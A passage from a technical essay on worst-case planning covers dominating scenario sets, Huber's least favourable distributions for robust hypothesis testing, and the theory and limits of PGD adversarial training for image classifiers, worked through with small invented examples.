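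In the last column, most scenarios were still redundant at 40 roads, but no single scenario was enough to make them redundant. A faster version of the decision-by-decision test checks whether one weighted average covers the deleted scenario on every available route. It removed 70.8% of scenarios at 15 roads but only 13.2% at 40, so finding much of the redundancy also takes a lot of computation.

Restricting the planner's decisions allows more scenarios to be removed, just as removing a lock from the shop made two thieves comparable. When Fairbrother and colleagues ignored the layout of the 15-road network and kept only a rule about how many roads a route uses, the uniform criterion removed 1.6% of scenarios instead of 43%. In another experiment, where the planner had to select a fixed number of items out of 40, the criterion had little effect until that number exceeded 28. When the planner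 has to take most of the items, the possible selections are similar, so a scenario with a high total cost is bad for nearly all of them.

### Keeping fewer scenarios at a known price

If too many scenarios remain, the planner can keep fewer by allowing some error. Suppose each kept scenario is a possible one or a weighted average of possible ones. Suppose also that for each $c$ in $U$, some weighted average $c'$ of the kept scenarios satisfies $\beta c'\ge c$ in every component, where $\beta\ge1$. Then for every decision, the highest cost over the kept scenarios is at least $1/\beta$ of the true worst-case cost. It never exceeds the true worst-case cost, because the cost under an average of possible scenarios can't exceed the cost under the worst of them. The previous section's bound for an attack that always causes at least a fixed fraction of the worst-case loss therefore applies, so the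 best decision against the kept set has a true worst-case cost of at most $\beta$ times the optimum.

For the bakery, let the kept set contain only (2.5, 2.5), the midpoint of $c^1$ and $c^2$. Multiplying it by 1.6 gives (4,4), which covers all three scenarios, so $\beta=1.6$. Every split is equally good under either (2.5, 2.5) or (4,4), so the bakery might buy everything from mill 1. Its true worst case would then be 4 instead of 2.5, which is worse by a factor of 1.6, exactly the most the bound allows.

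A much older method plans for the average of all $N$ scenarios. $N$ times the average is the sum of the scenarios, which is at least as large as each one if they are all non-negative. The decision is therefore within a factor $N$ of the optimum. This guarantee is weak when $N$ is large, but the method has to plan for only one scenario.

### Dominating sets when some decisions can wait

A relief agency buys supplies before a flood, and buys more once it knows which towns need them. Let $h$ list the demands of $m$ towns, $x$ the early purchases and $y(h)$ the later ones. The agency's problem has two stages:

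$$z(U)=\min_x\Big[c\cdot x+\max_{h\in U}\ \min_{y(h)}\ d\cdot y(h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax+By(h)\ge h.$$

Here $c$ and $d$ are prices, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ convert purchases into supplies for each town. The most expensive demand is always at a corner of $U$, but $U$ may have very many corners, or infinitely many if it is round.

Ben-Tal, El Housni and Goyal (2018), in *A Tractable Approach for designing Piecewise Affine Policies*, replace $U$ with a simpler set $\hat U$. They say that $\hat U$ dominates $U$ if for every demand $h$ in $U$ there is some $\hat h$ in $\hat U$ with $\hat h\ge h$ in every town. The scaling factor $\beta$ is the smallest number for which $\hat U\subseteq\beta U$, so dividing every demand in $\hat U$ by $\beta$ gives a demand in $U$. They also assume that $U$ is convex and that whenever a demand is possible, so is every smaller one. Then

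$$z(U)\ \le\ z(\hat U)\ \le\ \beta\,z(U).$$

To prove the left-hand inequality, suppose the agency uses the best plan for $\hat U$ and responds to each real demand $h$ as if it were the larger demand $\hat h$. This supplies every town and costs no more than the plan's worst case over $\hat U$. For the right-hand inequality, suppose the agency starts from the best plan for $U$. Any $\hat h$ in $\hat U$ is $\beta$ times some demand in $U$, so the agency can meet $\hat h$ by buying $\beta$ times what it would buy for that smaller demand, at $\beta$ times the cost.

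Suppose there are 16 towns and the squares of their demands sum to at most 1. A single dominating point must have a demand of at least 1 in every town, because any one town may need that much. The point $(1,\dots,1)$ has length 4, so $\beta=4$. Ben-Tal and colleagues instead use 17 corners. In each of the first 16, a different town has demand 2 and the others have none. In the last, every town has demand 0.5. The set $\hat U$ contains all weighted averages of these corners, and it has $\beta=2$ because halving any corner gives a point of length 1.

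This set does dominate $U$. For a demand $h$ of length 1, give the corner for town $i$ the weight $h_i^2/2$ and the even corner the weight $1/2$. The weights sum to 1, and town $i$ receives

$$2\cdot\frac{h_i^2}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac12\ =\ h_i^2+\frac14\ \ge\ h_i,$$

because $h_i^2-h_i+\frac14=(h_i-\frac12)^2$ is never negative. With $m$ towns, similar sets of $m+1$ corners give $\beta=m^{1/4}$, while a single point gives $\sqrt m$. The agency needs only one linear program, with one copy of the later purchases for each corner.

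It still needs a rule for responding to the real demand. Ben-Tal and colleagues use a simple formula to raise each $h$ to a larger demand, which may lie outside $\hat U$, so the rule's cost guarantee is $2\beta$ instead of $\beta$. In *Designing Tractable Piecewise Affine Policies for Multi-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, Thomä, Walther and Schiffer (2023) choose the corners so that the raised demand always stays inside $\hat U$, which removes the extra factor of 2. For the 16 towns, their factor is about 1.58.

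Thomä and colleagues also allow the demands to become known over several stages. The agency's response in March then can't depend on what happens in June, so they require each component of $\hat h$ to depend only on demands the agency already knows. Their formula meets this requirement because it takes the larger of the town's own demand and a fixed minimum.

The table compares the growth of the scaling factor in Ben-Tal and colleagues with the factors that the exact formulas of Thomä and colleagues give for 100 towns:

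| Uncertainty set | Growth of $\beta$ with $m$ (Ben-Tal and colleagues) | Factor at $m=100$ (Thomä and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of demands sum to at most 1 | $m^{1/4}$ | 2.3 |
| $p$-th powers of demands sum to at most 1 | $m^{(p-1)/p^2}$ | 2.1 for $p=3$ |
| Ellipsoid that treats all towns alike | $m^{2/5}$ | at most 4.6 |
| Each demand at most 1, total at most $k$ | $\min(k,\,m/k)$ | 5.5 for $k=10$ |
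| Any set that meets the assumptions | $\sqrt m$ | 21 |

The set with a limit $k$ on the total demand is a hard case. Suppose $k=\sqrt m$. With 100 towns, for example, the flood can fully hit any 10. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that for large $m$, no list of representatives whose length grows only polynomially with $m$ can bring the factor much below $\sqrt m$. Roughly, this is because a representative that covers 10 of the 100 towns shares on average only one town with a random group of 10. A short list therefore leaves some groups almost uncovered, and the planner has to inflate the representatives to compensate.

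The usual alternative to replacing the set is an affine policy, which is sometimes the better approximation. In an affine policy, the later purchases are a constant plus a fixed multiple of each demand. Ben-Tal and colleagues compared this with their own policy, which replaces the set, on random problems with $m=100$. When the squares of the demands had a limit, the affine policy cost on average 56% more than theirs and took about nine minutes to compute, while theirs took less than a tenth of a second. When the total demand had a limit, the affine policy cost about 11% less than theirs but still took over six minutes.

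They also construct a problem in which the best affine policy for $U$ costs more than the best affine policy for the dominating set $\hat U$, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$. This can happen because $\hat U$ has larger demands but doesn't contain $U$, so an affine policy that meets every demand in $\hat U$ may leave a town short at some smaller demand in $U$. The proof that $z(U)\le z(\hat U)$ relies on the agency being free to respond to $h$ as if it were $\hat h$. That response is generally not an affine function of $h$, so the order can reverse when the agency is restricted to affine policies.

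Thomä and colleagues point out that the method relies on averaging the responses at the corners, so it doesn't extend naturally to later decisions that have to be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. It also doesn't directly cover cases where the effect of a purchase is uncertain, because the worst case may then not be at a corner of the set.

### When a second decision-maker reacts

The relief agency makes both the early and the late purchases, and wants both to be cheap. In a bilevel problem, by contrast, a leader decides first and a follower with different aims decides afterwards. Henke studies a case in which the two must together select a fixed number of items. The follower selects the items cheapest for him, but the leader bears her own cost for every item that either of them selects. She knows only an interval for each of the follower's costs, and plans for the values that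 would make her total cost highest.

In this problem the worst case need not have every cost at its upper limit. Here is a small invented example. A city needs one road surface. It can choose concrete itself, which costs it 6 in maintenance, or let a contractor choose between asphalt and gravel:

| Surface | Maintenance cost to the city | Building cost to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 1 | between 2 and 4 |
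| Gravel | 10 | between 3 and 5 |

With both building costs at their upper limits, asphalt costs the contractor 4 and gravel 5, so he chooses asphalt and the city pays 1. A city that plans for this scenario leaves the choice to him. But if asphalt costs 4 and gravel 3, he chooses gravel and the city pays 10. The robust choice is concrete, which costs the city 6. The city would make the same mistake if it planned for both costs at their lower limits, because asphalt is cheaper there too.

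Componentwise dominance fails here because the city's loss doesn't rise steadily with the contractor's costs. Those costs affect the city only through the order in which he ranks the surfaces. The order of two surfaces is fixed unless their cost intervals overlap, in which case either can come first. Henke's algorithm uses this to find the worst selection the contractor could make. It then sets the costs of the surfaces in that selection to their lower limits and all other costs to their upper limits. The city's choice is one of the algorithm's inputs, so the city has to run it again for each choice it considers.

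The algorithm uses only the ends of each cost interval, so in this selection problem a finite list of possible values for each cost gives the same worst cases as the whole interval from the lowest value to the highest. Henke warns that this is a special property of the problem. In ordinary robust optimisation with linear costs, adding averages of the scenarios never changes the worst case, but in bilevel problems it can.

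### One worst-case model for every state

In each state of a Markov decision process, the decision-maker takes an action and incurs a cost, and the system then moves to its next state at random. The probabilities of these moves form the transition model, which may be uncertain. For a fixed policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state, let $P_s$ be the set of possible probability distributions over the state that follows $s$.

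The uncertainty is rectangular if the probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. The set of possible models is then a product of the sets $P_s$, just as the box of flour prices was a product of intervals. In this case, a single model is the worst for every starting state. Garud Iyengar published a version of this result in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

To see why it holds, let $\gamma<1$ be a discount on future costs, $c(s)$ the cost in state $s$, and $V$ the solution of

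$$V(s)=\max_{p\in P_s}\Big[c(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Because of rectangularity, the probabilities that attain the maximum in each state together form a possible model, and the total cost under that model is $V(s)$. With any other possible model, the expression in brackets is at most $V(s)$ in every state. If we put these values back into the right-hand side and repeat, they never rise, and they approach the total cost under the other model. That cost is therefore at most $V(s)$ from every starting state.

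Different policies may have different worst models, so this one isn't necessarily the greatest attack against every defence. But it makes the search for a good policy manageable. If the uncertainty is also independent across actions, the decision-maker can put a minimum over actions in front of the maximum and solve the equation state by state.

Without rectangularity, the worst models for different states may be incompatible. Suppose a delivery van takes either a north road or a south road, and a storm will hit one of them. The van has an 80% chance of getting stuck on the road with the storm and a 20% chance on the other. Getting stuck costs 10:

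| Storm | Expected cost on the north road | Expected cost on the south road |
|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 2 |
| South | 2 | 8 |

No single storm is the worst for both roads. If the van is equally likely to be on either road, its expected cost is 5 wherever the storm goes. A planner who picks the worst storm separately for each state in effect puts the storm on both roads at once, and gets an expected cost of 8. This is the same mistake as using the prices (4,4) in the bakery example, and it overstates the worst case by the same factor of 1.6.

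## When does one pair of distributions stand for every possible contamination of the data?

The van's planner could not find one storm that was the worst for both roads. Statisticians have a similar problem when they use data to decide between two explanations and know only roughly what data each would produce. For some kinds of uncertainty, though, they can find a single worst case in advance, and it stays the worst no matter how many observations they collect.

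Suppose an inspector knows that a coin comes from one of two workshops. Coins from workshop 0 land heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and coins from workshop 1 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. She tosses the coin and names a workshop. Hypothesis $H_0$ is that the coin comes from workshop 0, and $H_1$ is that it comes from workshop 1. A false alarm is naming workshop 1 when $H_0$ is true, and a miss is naming workshop 0 when $H_1$ is true. The defence is her rule for naming a workshop, which is a statistical test. An attack is a pair of coins, one from each range, because the attacker needs a coin to use under each hypothesis.

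If she knew both probabilities exactly, her best test would use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability under $H_1$ of what she saw divided by its probability under $H_0$. She would name workshop 1 when the ratio exceeded a threshold $\lambda$ that depends on how bad each error would be for her.

The two coins that are hardest to tell apart have heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The ratio is 7/3 for heads and 3/7 for tails, so with a threshold of 1 she names workshop 1 on heads and workshop 0 on tails. Every coin from workshop 0 lands heads at most 30% of the time, and every coin from workshop 1 lands tails at most 30% of the time, so after one toss she errs with probability at most 30%, whichever workshop the coin came from.

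This is an example of a least favourable pair. Let $\mathcal P_0$ and $\mathcal P_1$ be the sets of distributions allowed under the two hypotheses. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber gave a condition for a pair $(Q_0,Q_1)$ from these sets, with probabilities (or densities) $q_0$ and $q_1$, to be least favourable. Write $r=q_1/q_0$ for the pair's likelihood ratio. For every allowed $P_0$ and $P_1$ and every threshold $\lambda\ge0$,

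$$P_0(r>\lambda)\ \le\ Q_0(r>\lambda),\qquad P_1(r\le\lambda)\ \le\ Q_1(r\le\lambda).$$

For the likelihood-ratio test built from $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, the left-hand inequality means that no allowed distribution makes a false alarm more likely than $Q_0$ does. The right-hand inequality means that none makes a miss more likely than $Q_1$ does.

The coins 0.3 and 0.7 are not the worst pair against every test, so they are not a greatest attack in the sense of the earlier sections. For example, under a bad test that names workshop 1 on tails, the 0.1 coin would cause a false alarm 90% of the time and the 0.3 coin only 70%. But the pair doesn't have to be the worst against every test. As with defence D3 earlier, the best defence against one attack is a robust optimum if that attack is also the most damaging one against that defence. Huber's condition ensures that the pair is the most damaging attack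 against the best test for that pair.

### From one toss to many

If the inspector tosses three times and goes with the majority, the 0.3 coin misleads her 21.6% of the time, and no other coin from workshop 0 misleads her more often. We can simulate each toss by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting it as heads if the number is below the coin's heads probability. Using the same numbers for every coin, the 0.3 coin shows heads whenever a coin with a smaller probability does, so it never shows fewer heads.

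The argument also works if the attacker swaps coins between tosses, even in response to earlier results. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) explain in *Minimax Robust Detection* that any pair that meets Huber's condition stays least favourable for every sample size. Independent draws from the pair are the worst case even when observations can depend on each other, as long as each observation, given the earlier ones, still has an allowed distribution.

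### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

Huber's main application was to data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations may come from any distribution $h$ the attacker chooses. If $p$ is the distribution of clean data, the allowed distributions have the form $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon h$.

Take an invented smoke detector with four possible readings, and let up to 10% of them be faulty:

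| Reading | Clean: no fire | Clean: fire | Ratio | Least favourable: no fire | Least favourable: fire | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50% | 2% | 0.04 | 45% | 11.8% | 0.26 |
| Low | 32% | 16% | 0.5 | 28.8% | 14.4% | 0.5 |
| High | 16% | 32% | 2 | 14.4% | 28.8% | 2 |
| Very high | 2% | 50% | 25 | 11.8% | 45% | 3.8 |

When there is no fire, the attacker makes every faulty reading "very high". When there is a fire, he makes every faulty reading "very low". The general formulas are

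$$q_0(x)=\max\{c_0\,p_1(x),\ (1-\varepsilon)p_0(x)\},\qquad q_1(x)=\max\{c_1\,p_0(x),\ (1-\varepsilon)p_1(x)\},$$

where the constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ make each distribution sum to 1. In the example both are 0.236.

The new ratio equals the clean one in the middle of the range, but it never goes above 3.8 or below 0.26. Huber's test is therefore an ordinary likelihood-ratio test with the extreme ratios clipped. Suppose the detector gives one very high reading and three low ones. Multiplying the clean ratios gives $25\times(1/2)^3\approx3.1$, which points to a fire. With clipping, the very high reading counts for slightly less than two high ones, and the product falls to about 0.48, which points to no fire.

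To check Huber's condition, let $A$ be the set of readings that set off the alarm. Faulty readings are at most a tenth of the data, so the false-alarm rate is at most $0.9\,p_0(A)+0.1$. It reaches this bound if every faulty reading falls in $A$. The least favourable distribution makes every faulty reading "very high", which is in $A$ for any threshold that can set off the alarm, so it reaches the bound at all of those thresholds. With heavier contamination, the attacker spreads the faulty readings over several values, but only those where the ratio equals the upper clip.

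These faulty readings look like data from a real fire, where "very high" is the most common reading, rather than like wild outliers. Fauß and colleagues also find, in their examples with bell-shaped distributions, that the worst contamination imitates clean data from the opposite hypothesis. They conclude that contamination close to the worst case is a practical danger, for instance from a defective sensor.

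Every test fails if enough of the data can be contaminated. Once 39% of the detector's readings may be faulty, the two sets of allowed distributions overlap. The attacker can then make the data look the same with and without a fire, so no test does better than guessing.

### The Huber–Strassen theorem

In 1973 Huber and Volker Strassen published a general condition for such pairs to exist. For any event $A$, meaning any set of possible observations, let $v(A)$ be the highest probability that an allowed distribution gives it. This function is an example of a capacity, which resembles a probability except that the values for separate events need not add up. It is 2-alternating if for all events $A$ and $B$

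$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\ \le\ v(A)+v(B).$$

This means that adding an outcome to an event raises its worst-case probability by the same amount or less when the event is already larger. Contamination has this property. If $A$ and $B$ share no outcomes, $\varepsilon$ is added twice on the right-hand side but only once for their union, because the attacker controls only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. If they overlap, the two sides are equal.

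By the theorem, a pair that satisfies Huber's condition exists when each hypothesis contains every distribution $P$ with $P(A)\le v(A)$ for all events $A$, and $v$ is 2-alternating. The theorem also requires continuity conditions, which always hold when there are finitely many possible observations.

One pair works for all thresholds because the alarm regions are nested, since lowering the threshold only adds outcomes to the region. With a 2-alternating capacity, one distribution can reach the worst-case probability of every region in such a chain. The construction starts with the smallest region and adds one outcome at a time, giving each new outcome a probability equal to the amount by which it raises $v$. The inequality ensures that the resulting distribution does not exceed $v$ on any other event, so it is allowed. The harder part of the theorem is that the regions depend on the pair,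 since they come from its likelihood ratio. Once a pair works for one observation at all thresholds, the argument with the random numbers extends the result to any number of observations.

It matters that the hypothesis contains every distribution below the capacity. Suppose a machine dispenses red, white and blue tokens in the proportions 60/20/20 under $H_1$, and the attacker has these options under $H_0$:

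| Distribution under $H_0$ | Red / white / blue | False alarms if only red counts | False alarms if red or white counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 20 / 60 | 20% | 40% |
| B | 10 / 45 / 45 | 10% | 55% |
| C | 20 / 35 / 45 | 20% | 55% |

If only A and B are possible, neither of them, nor any mixture of the two, is the worst case for both rules. The worst-case probabilities satisfy the 2-alternating inequality, but the set lacks C. C gives no event a probability above its worst-case value, and it is as bad as A under one rule and as bad as B under the other. If C is also allowed, both worst-case rates stay the same and the inspector can plan for C alone.

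The 2-alternating condition is also necessary in a limited sense. Suppose that for any two nested events, some allowed distribution $Q$ is the worst for both. Apply this to $A\cap B$ and $A\cup B$:

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)=Q(A\cup B)+Q(A\cap B)=Q(A)+Q(B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

So if the inequality fails, some nested pair of events has no common worst distribution, and a test that uses those events at two of its thresholds has no single worst case, though a particular test may never use them. Fauß and Zoubir (2015) point out in *Old Bands, New Tracks* that a robust test for one fixed threshold and a single observation also needs much less, because the distributions it defends against have to be the worst only at that threshold.

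Their own paper covers density bands, where the density of the data may lie anywhere between a lower and an upper curve. A least favourable pair always exists for these bands, and they compute it by repeatedly adjusting each distribution to the other. The resulting test sometimes ignores observations that are nearly neutral between the hypotheses, because small errors in the model could account for such weak evidence, and ties then become common. In one example in the survey by Fauß and colleagues, the false-alarm rate is 12.5% or 50.7% depending on how the test treats a ratio of exactly 1, so a good test may have to break ties at random.

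### Adding, deleting and replacing data

Instead of adding data, an attacker might selectively delete observations, as long as a fixed share survives on average. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that a least favourable pair exists for this case too. If the share is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, the capacity is $\min\{(1+\varepsilon)p(A),1\}$, which is 2-alternating.

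They compare deletion with Huber's contamination and with a stronger attack, replacement, which may change the distribution by up to $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Their measure is the sample complexity, the smallest number of observations for which the worst-case rates of false alarms and misses sum to at most 10%. When a least favourable pair exists, it is within constant factors of

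$$\frac{1}{\sum_x\big(\sqrt{q_0(x)}-\sqrt{q_1(x)}\big)^2}.$$

Their formulas give these results for the smoke detector, when the attack affects 10% of the data:

| Attack | Ratio for a very high reading | Rough amount of data needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1 |
| Deletion | 20 | 1.2 |
| Contamination | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Replacement | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Deletion does little here because the attacker can't invent very high readings. He can only make them relatively more common by hiding others.

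Replacing 10% of the data can produce anything that deleting or contaminating 10% can. An inspector who doesn't know which attack to expect can therefore plan for replacement. Withstanding replacement at level $\varepsilon$ takes no more data than withstanding contamination at $2\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the distributions. Vallinayagam and colleagues also allow the attacker to see the whole dataset before acting. This changes the sample complexity by no more than a small percentage change in $\varepsilon$ would, again up to constant factors.

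But they construct two distributions over just three outcomes for which a slight increase in $\varepsilon$ raises the sample complexity by more than any constant factor. An inspector who knows only a range for $\varepsilon$ has to plan for its upper end, and may need far more data than the true level requires. Planning for too little contamination is worse, because for some distributions, if the true level is slightly above the level she planned for, the two error rates of her test sum to nearly 1 when there is a lot of data, which is no better than guessing.

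### Pairs that are worst for only one criterion

For many other uncertainty sets, a least favourable pair exists only for a particular cost and sample size. Fauß and colleagues report, for example, that no pair works for all thresholds and sample sizes when the set contains every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common measure of how far one distribution is from another) of a known one.

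Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, consider sets of all distributions near the training data in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They find the pair of distributions that maximises the sum of the two error rates for one new observation. This problem is convex, so it is relatively easy to solve.

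In their small example, the training data are one point at −2 for $H_0$ and two points at 1 and 3 for $H_1$, and the attacker may move probability by an average distance of 1. This is the least favourable pair:

| Point | Under $H_0$ | Under $H_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Knowing the least favourable pair is not enough to find the robust test. The two distributions in this pair tie at the point 1, and every way of breaking the tie works equally well against them, but not against other attacks. The robust test accepts $H_0$ there with probability 0.4, and its two worst-case error rates sum to 0.60. An attacker restricted to these three points could raise the sum to 0.67 if the test always chose $H_1$ at the tie, or to 1.2, which is worse than guessing, if it always chose $H_0$.

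For several observations, Xie and colleagues average the single-observation results and take the majority. They prove an upper bound on the error of this vote, but they don't prove that the vote is the best test. The bound shrinks with more data only if the single-observation sum is below one half, so it gives no guarantee in the example above.

With more than two hypotheses, there is generally no single worst case, even for contamination. Suppose a third workshop makes coins that land heads with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Its 0.45 coin is the hardest to tell from workshop 0's, and its 0.55 coin is the hardest to tell from workshop 1's. Which coin is worse for the inspector depends on which confusion matters more to her. She could test each pair of workshops separately, using the least favourable distributions for that pair. But when the coin comes from the third workshop, neither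 hypothesis in her test of workshop 0 against workshop 1 is true, so the test's guarantee does not apply.

The same difficulty arises when a decision comes with an estimate, as when a radar operator wants to know whether there is a target and, if so, where it is. In *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation*, Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir (2026) argue that no condition as strong as Huber and Strassen's can exist here. They support this with an analogy rather than a proof, comparing estimating a position to choosing among infinitely many hypotheses. Their least favourable distributions are the worst for one particular weighting of detection and estimation errors. If the operator instead limits false alarms and misses and minimises the estimation error, Reinhard and colleagues need separate worst-case distributions for the detection errors and the estimation errors. These distributions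 also depend on the operator's procedure, so their algorithm has to search for the distributions and the procedure together.

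## Does adversarial training against the strongest attack protect against the rest?

The radar operator could not look up the worst-case distributions before designing her procedure, because they depended on it. Similarly, the most damaging change to a neural network's input picture depends on the network's parameters. Training changes those parameters, so adversarial training recomputes its attacks at every update.

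The earlier proof would apply directly if the training attack found the most damaging change in every picture's universal attack set. But real training attacks can miss the worst change in the set they search, and that set can leave out changes a real attacker would make.

### One update, and why it should help

To train their CIFAR-10 classifiers, Mądry and colleagues began each update with seven PGD steps of 2 levels, within a budget of 8 levels out of 255. They then held the attacked pictures fixed and adjusted the parameters slightly to lower the average loss on those pictures. PGD started from a new random point each time a picture came up, so one run per update was enough.

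Freezing the pictures looks like a mistake, because the attacker would pick different changes once the parameters have moved. We saw earlier that Danskin's theorem justifies it when a single change is the most damaging. The full theorem also covers ties. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one picture and $W(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ the worst case. Assume that the attack set is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. As the parameters move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

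$$W'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in M(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $M(\theta)$ contains the changes that tie for most damaging at $\theta$. If there is only one such change, $\delta^*$, the maximum has a single term. Moving against its gradient, with $h=-\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, gives a rate of $-\lVert\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)\rVert^2$. This is negative unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss, even after the attacker has adapted to the new parameters.

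A one-parameter example shows why the attacker's adaptation matters little when the training step is small. Let the loss be $g=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. At $\theta=0.6$ the most damaging change is $\delta=0.6$, which causes a loss of 0.18. A trainer who freezes that change and lowers $\theta$ to 0.5 expects the loss to fall to 0.12. The attacker then switches to $\delta=0.5$, which raises the loss to 0.125. The switch adds only 0.005 because near a maximum a small shift in $\delta$ hardly affects the loss. Halving the step in $\theta$ would cut this gain to a quarter.

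Adversarial training can lower the worst-case loss and still leave it high. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks gave every picture the same label when trained on PGD, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training.

### Steps that raise the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues went further than the theorem and claimed that the gradient at any most damaging change gives a descent direction, even when several changes are equally damaging. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

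The error is in the last line of the original proof. The proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient, then concludes that the loss must fall when they move the other way. That inference holds for smooth functions, but not at a kink like the one in the earlier example, where the worst-case loss was $|\theta|$.

Often there is a direction that helps, and the trainer has just picked the wrong one. Say that two changes tie, and that the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). If both losses are linear in the parameters, a step of size $t$ has these effects:

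| Step | Loss under first change | Loss under second change | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against (2, 1) | falls by $5t$ | rises by $t$ | rises by $t$ |
| Against (−1, 1) | rises by $t$ | falls by $2t$ | rises by $t$ |
| Against (0, 1) | falls by $t$ | falls by $t$ | falls by $t$ |

The vector (0, 1) is a weighted average of the two gradients, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Latorre and colleagues propose a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that looks for such an average at every update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as taking a finite list of attacked inputs and choosing the weights that give the best direction.

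If the loss is convex in the parameters, the mistake is less serious. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the weighted averages of the tied gradients are exactly the subgradients of the worst-case loss. Following subgradients with shrinking steps still leads to the minimum, even if some steps increase the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

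Exact ties are probably rare, but a near-tie causes the same problem if the step is too long. If the two losses in the example start at 1.00 and 0.99, a step against (2, 1) with $t=0.05$ changes them to 0.75 and 1.04, so the worst case rises from 1.00 to 1.04. With $t=0.005$ they become 0.975 and 0.995, and the worst case falls to 0.995.

The flaw seems to matter less in practice than one might fear. Latorre and colleagues report that their method makes CIFAR-10 networks robust faster early in training, but only for networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales a layer's values across each batch). Ordinary PGD training still does better for networks with batch normalisation and ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero. They say current theory can't explain this.

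A worse problem for the theory is that PGD may return a change that is not among the most damaging. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem that allows for kinks in the network itself, but the theorem still needs at least one change that attains the maximum loss. With the wrong change, the gradient can be zero. Suppose one change causes a loss of 1 whatever the parameters are, while another causes a loss of 2 that training could reduce. If the attack returns the first change, training stops without reducing the larger loss.

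*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to PGD training, and relies instead on the observation that the training works, at least against the kind of change the model trained on. Mądry and colleagues also rely on observation, reporting that their loss under attack fell steadily throughout training. This is decent evidence that the updates help against PGD, but whether they help against the true worst case depends on how close PGD comes to it.

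### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

Mądry and colleagues claimed that adversarial training against the strongest attack comes close to protecting against the rest. They argued that a network robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack, meaning every attack that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

They based this on restarts. First they ran PGD 20 times on individual pictures, from a different random point each time. The loss climbed quickly, levelled off, and ended at similar heights. Then they took five pictures from each of two datasets (CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits) and ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each one. The final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, both for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones. The changes that produced these losses were about as far apart as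 random points in the attack set. (Near-ties are therefore probably common, though this doesn't tell us how often their gradients conflict.)

They also tested their trained networks against other attacks. On CIFAR-10, their larger network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD and 46.8% when PGD instead maximised Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack loss. Attacks computed on other networks were weaker, leaving accuracy at 64.2% or higher. On digits, PGD was again the strongest attack they tried.

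Mądry and colleagues call the claim a conjecture and say that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. If 100,000 random starts never reach such a maximum, we can be fairly sure that PGD finds one from fewer than about 1 in 33,000 starts, but another algorithm might reach it from most starts. Ten pictures are too few to estimate how often a dataset contains exceptions.

Their own digit results also show that restarts can matter. With 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 91.8% when the attacker used one starting point and 89.3% when it could try 20, so for about one digit in 40 the attack succeeded only with the extra starts. This is compatible with tightly clustered losses, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label.

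Later tests give the claim qualified support. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tested CIFAR-10 networks against both PGD (50 steps from each of 10 starts) and AutoAttack, the set of four attacks mentioned earlier. A network trained on seven-step PGD had 43.9% accuracy under PGD and 43.4% under AutoAttack. For some networks trained with less computation, accuracy was five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, so these gaps don't clearly contradict a conjecture about gradient attacks. But a defender who wants to know the worst case should test against more than PGD, especially if the network was trained on something else.

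### How a model can collapse during training

PGD with seven steps needs seven gradient computations before each update, while FGSM needs one. Using FGSM instead is reasonable when the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often close to linear across the attack set, so FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD.

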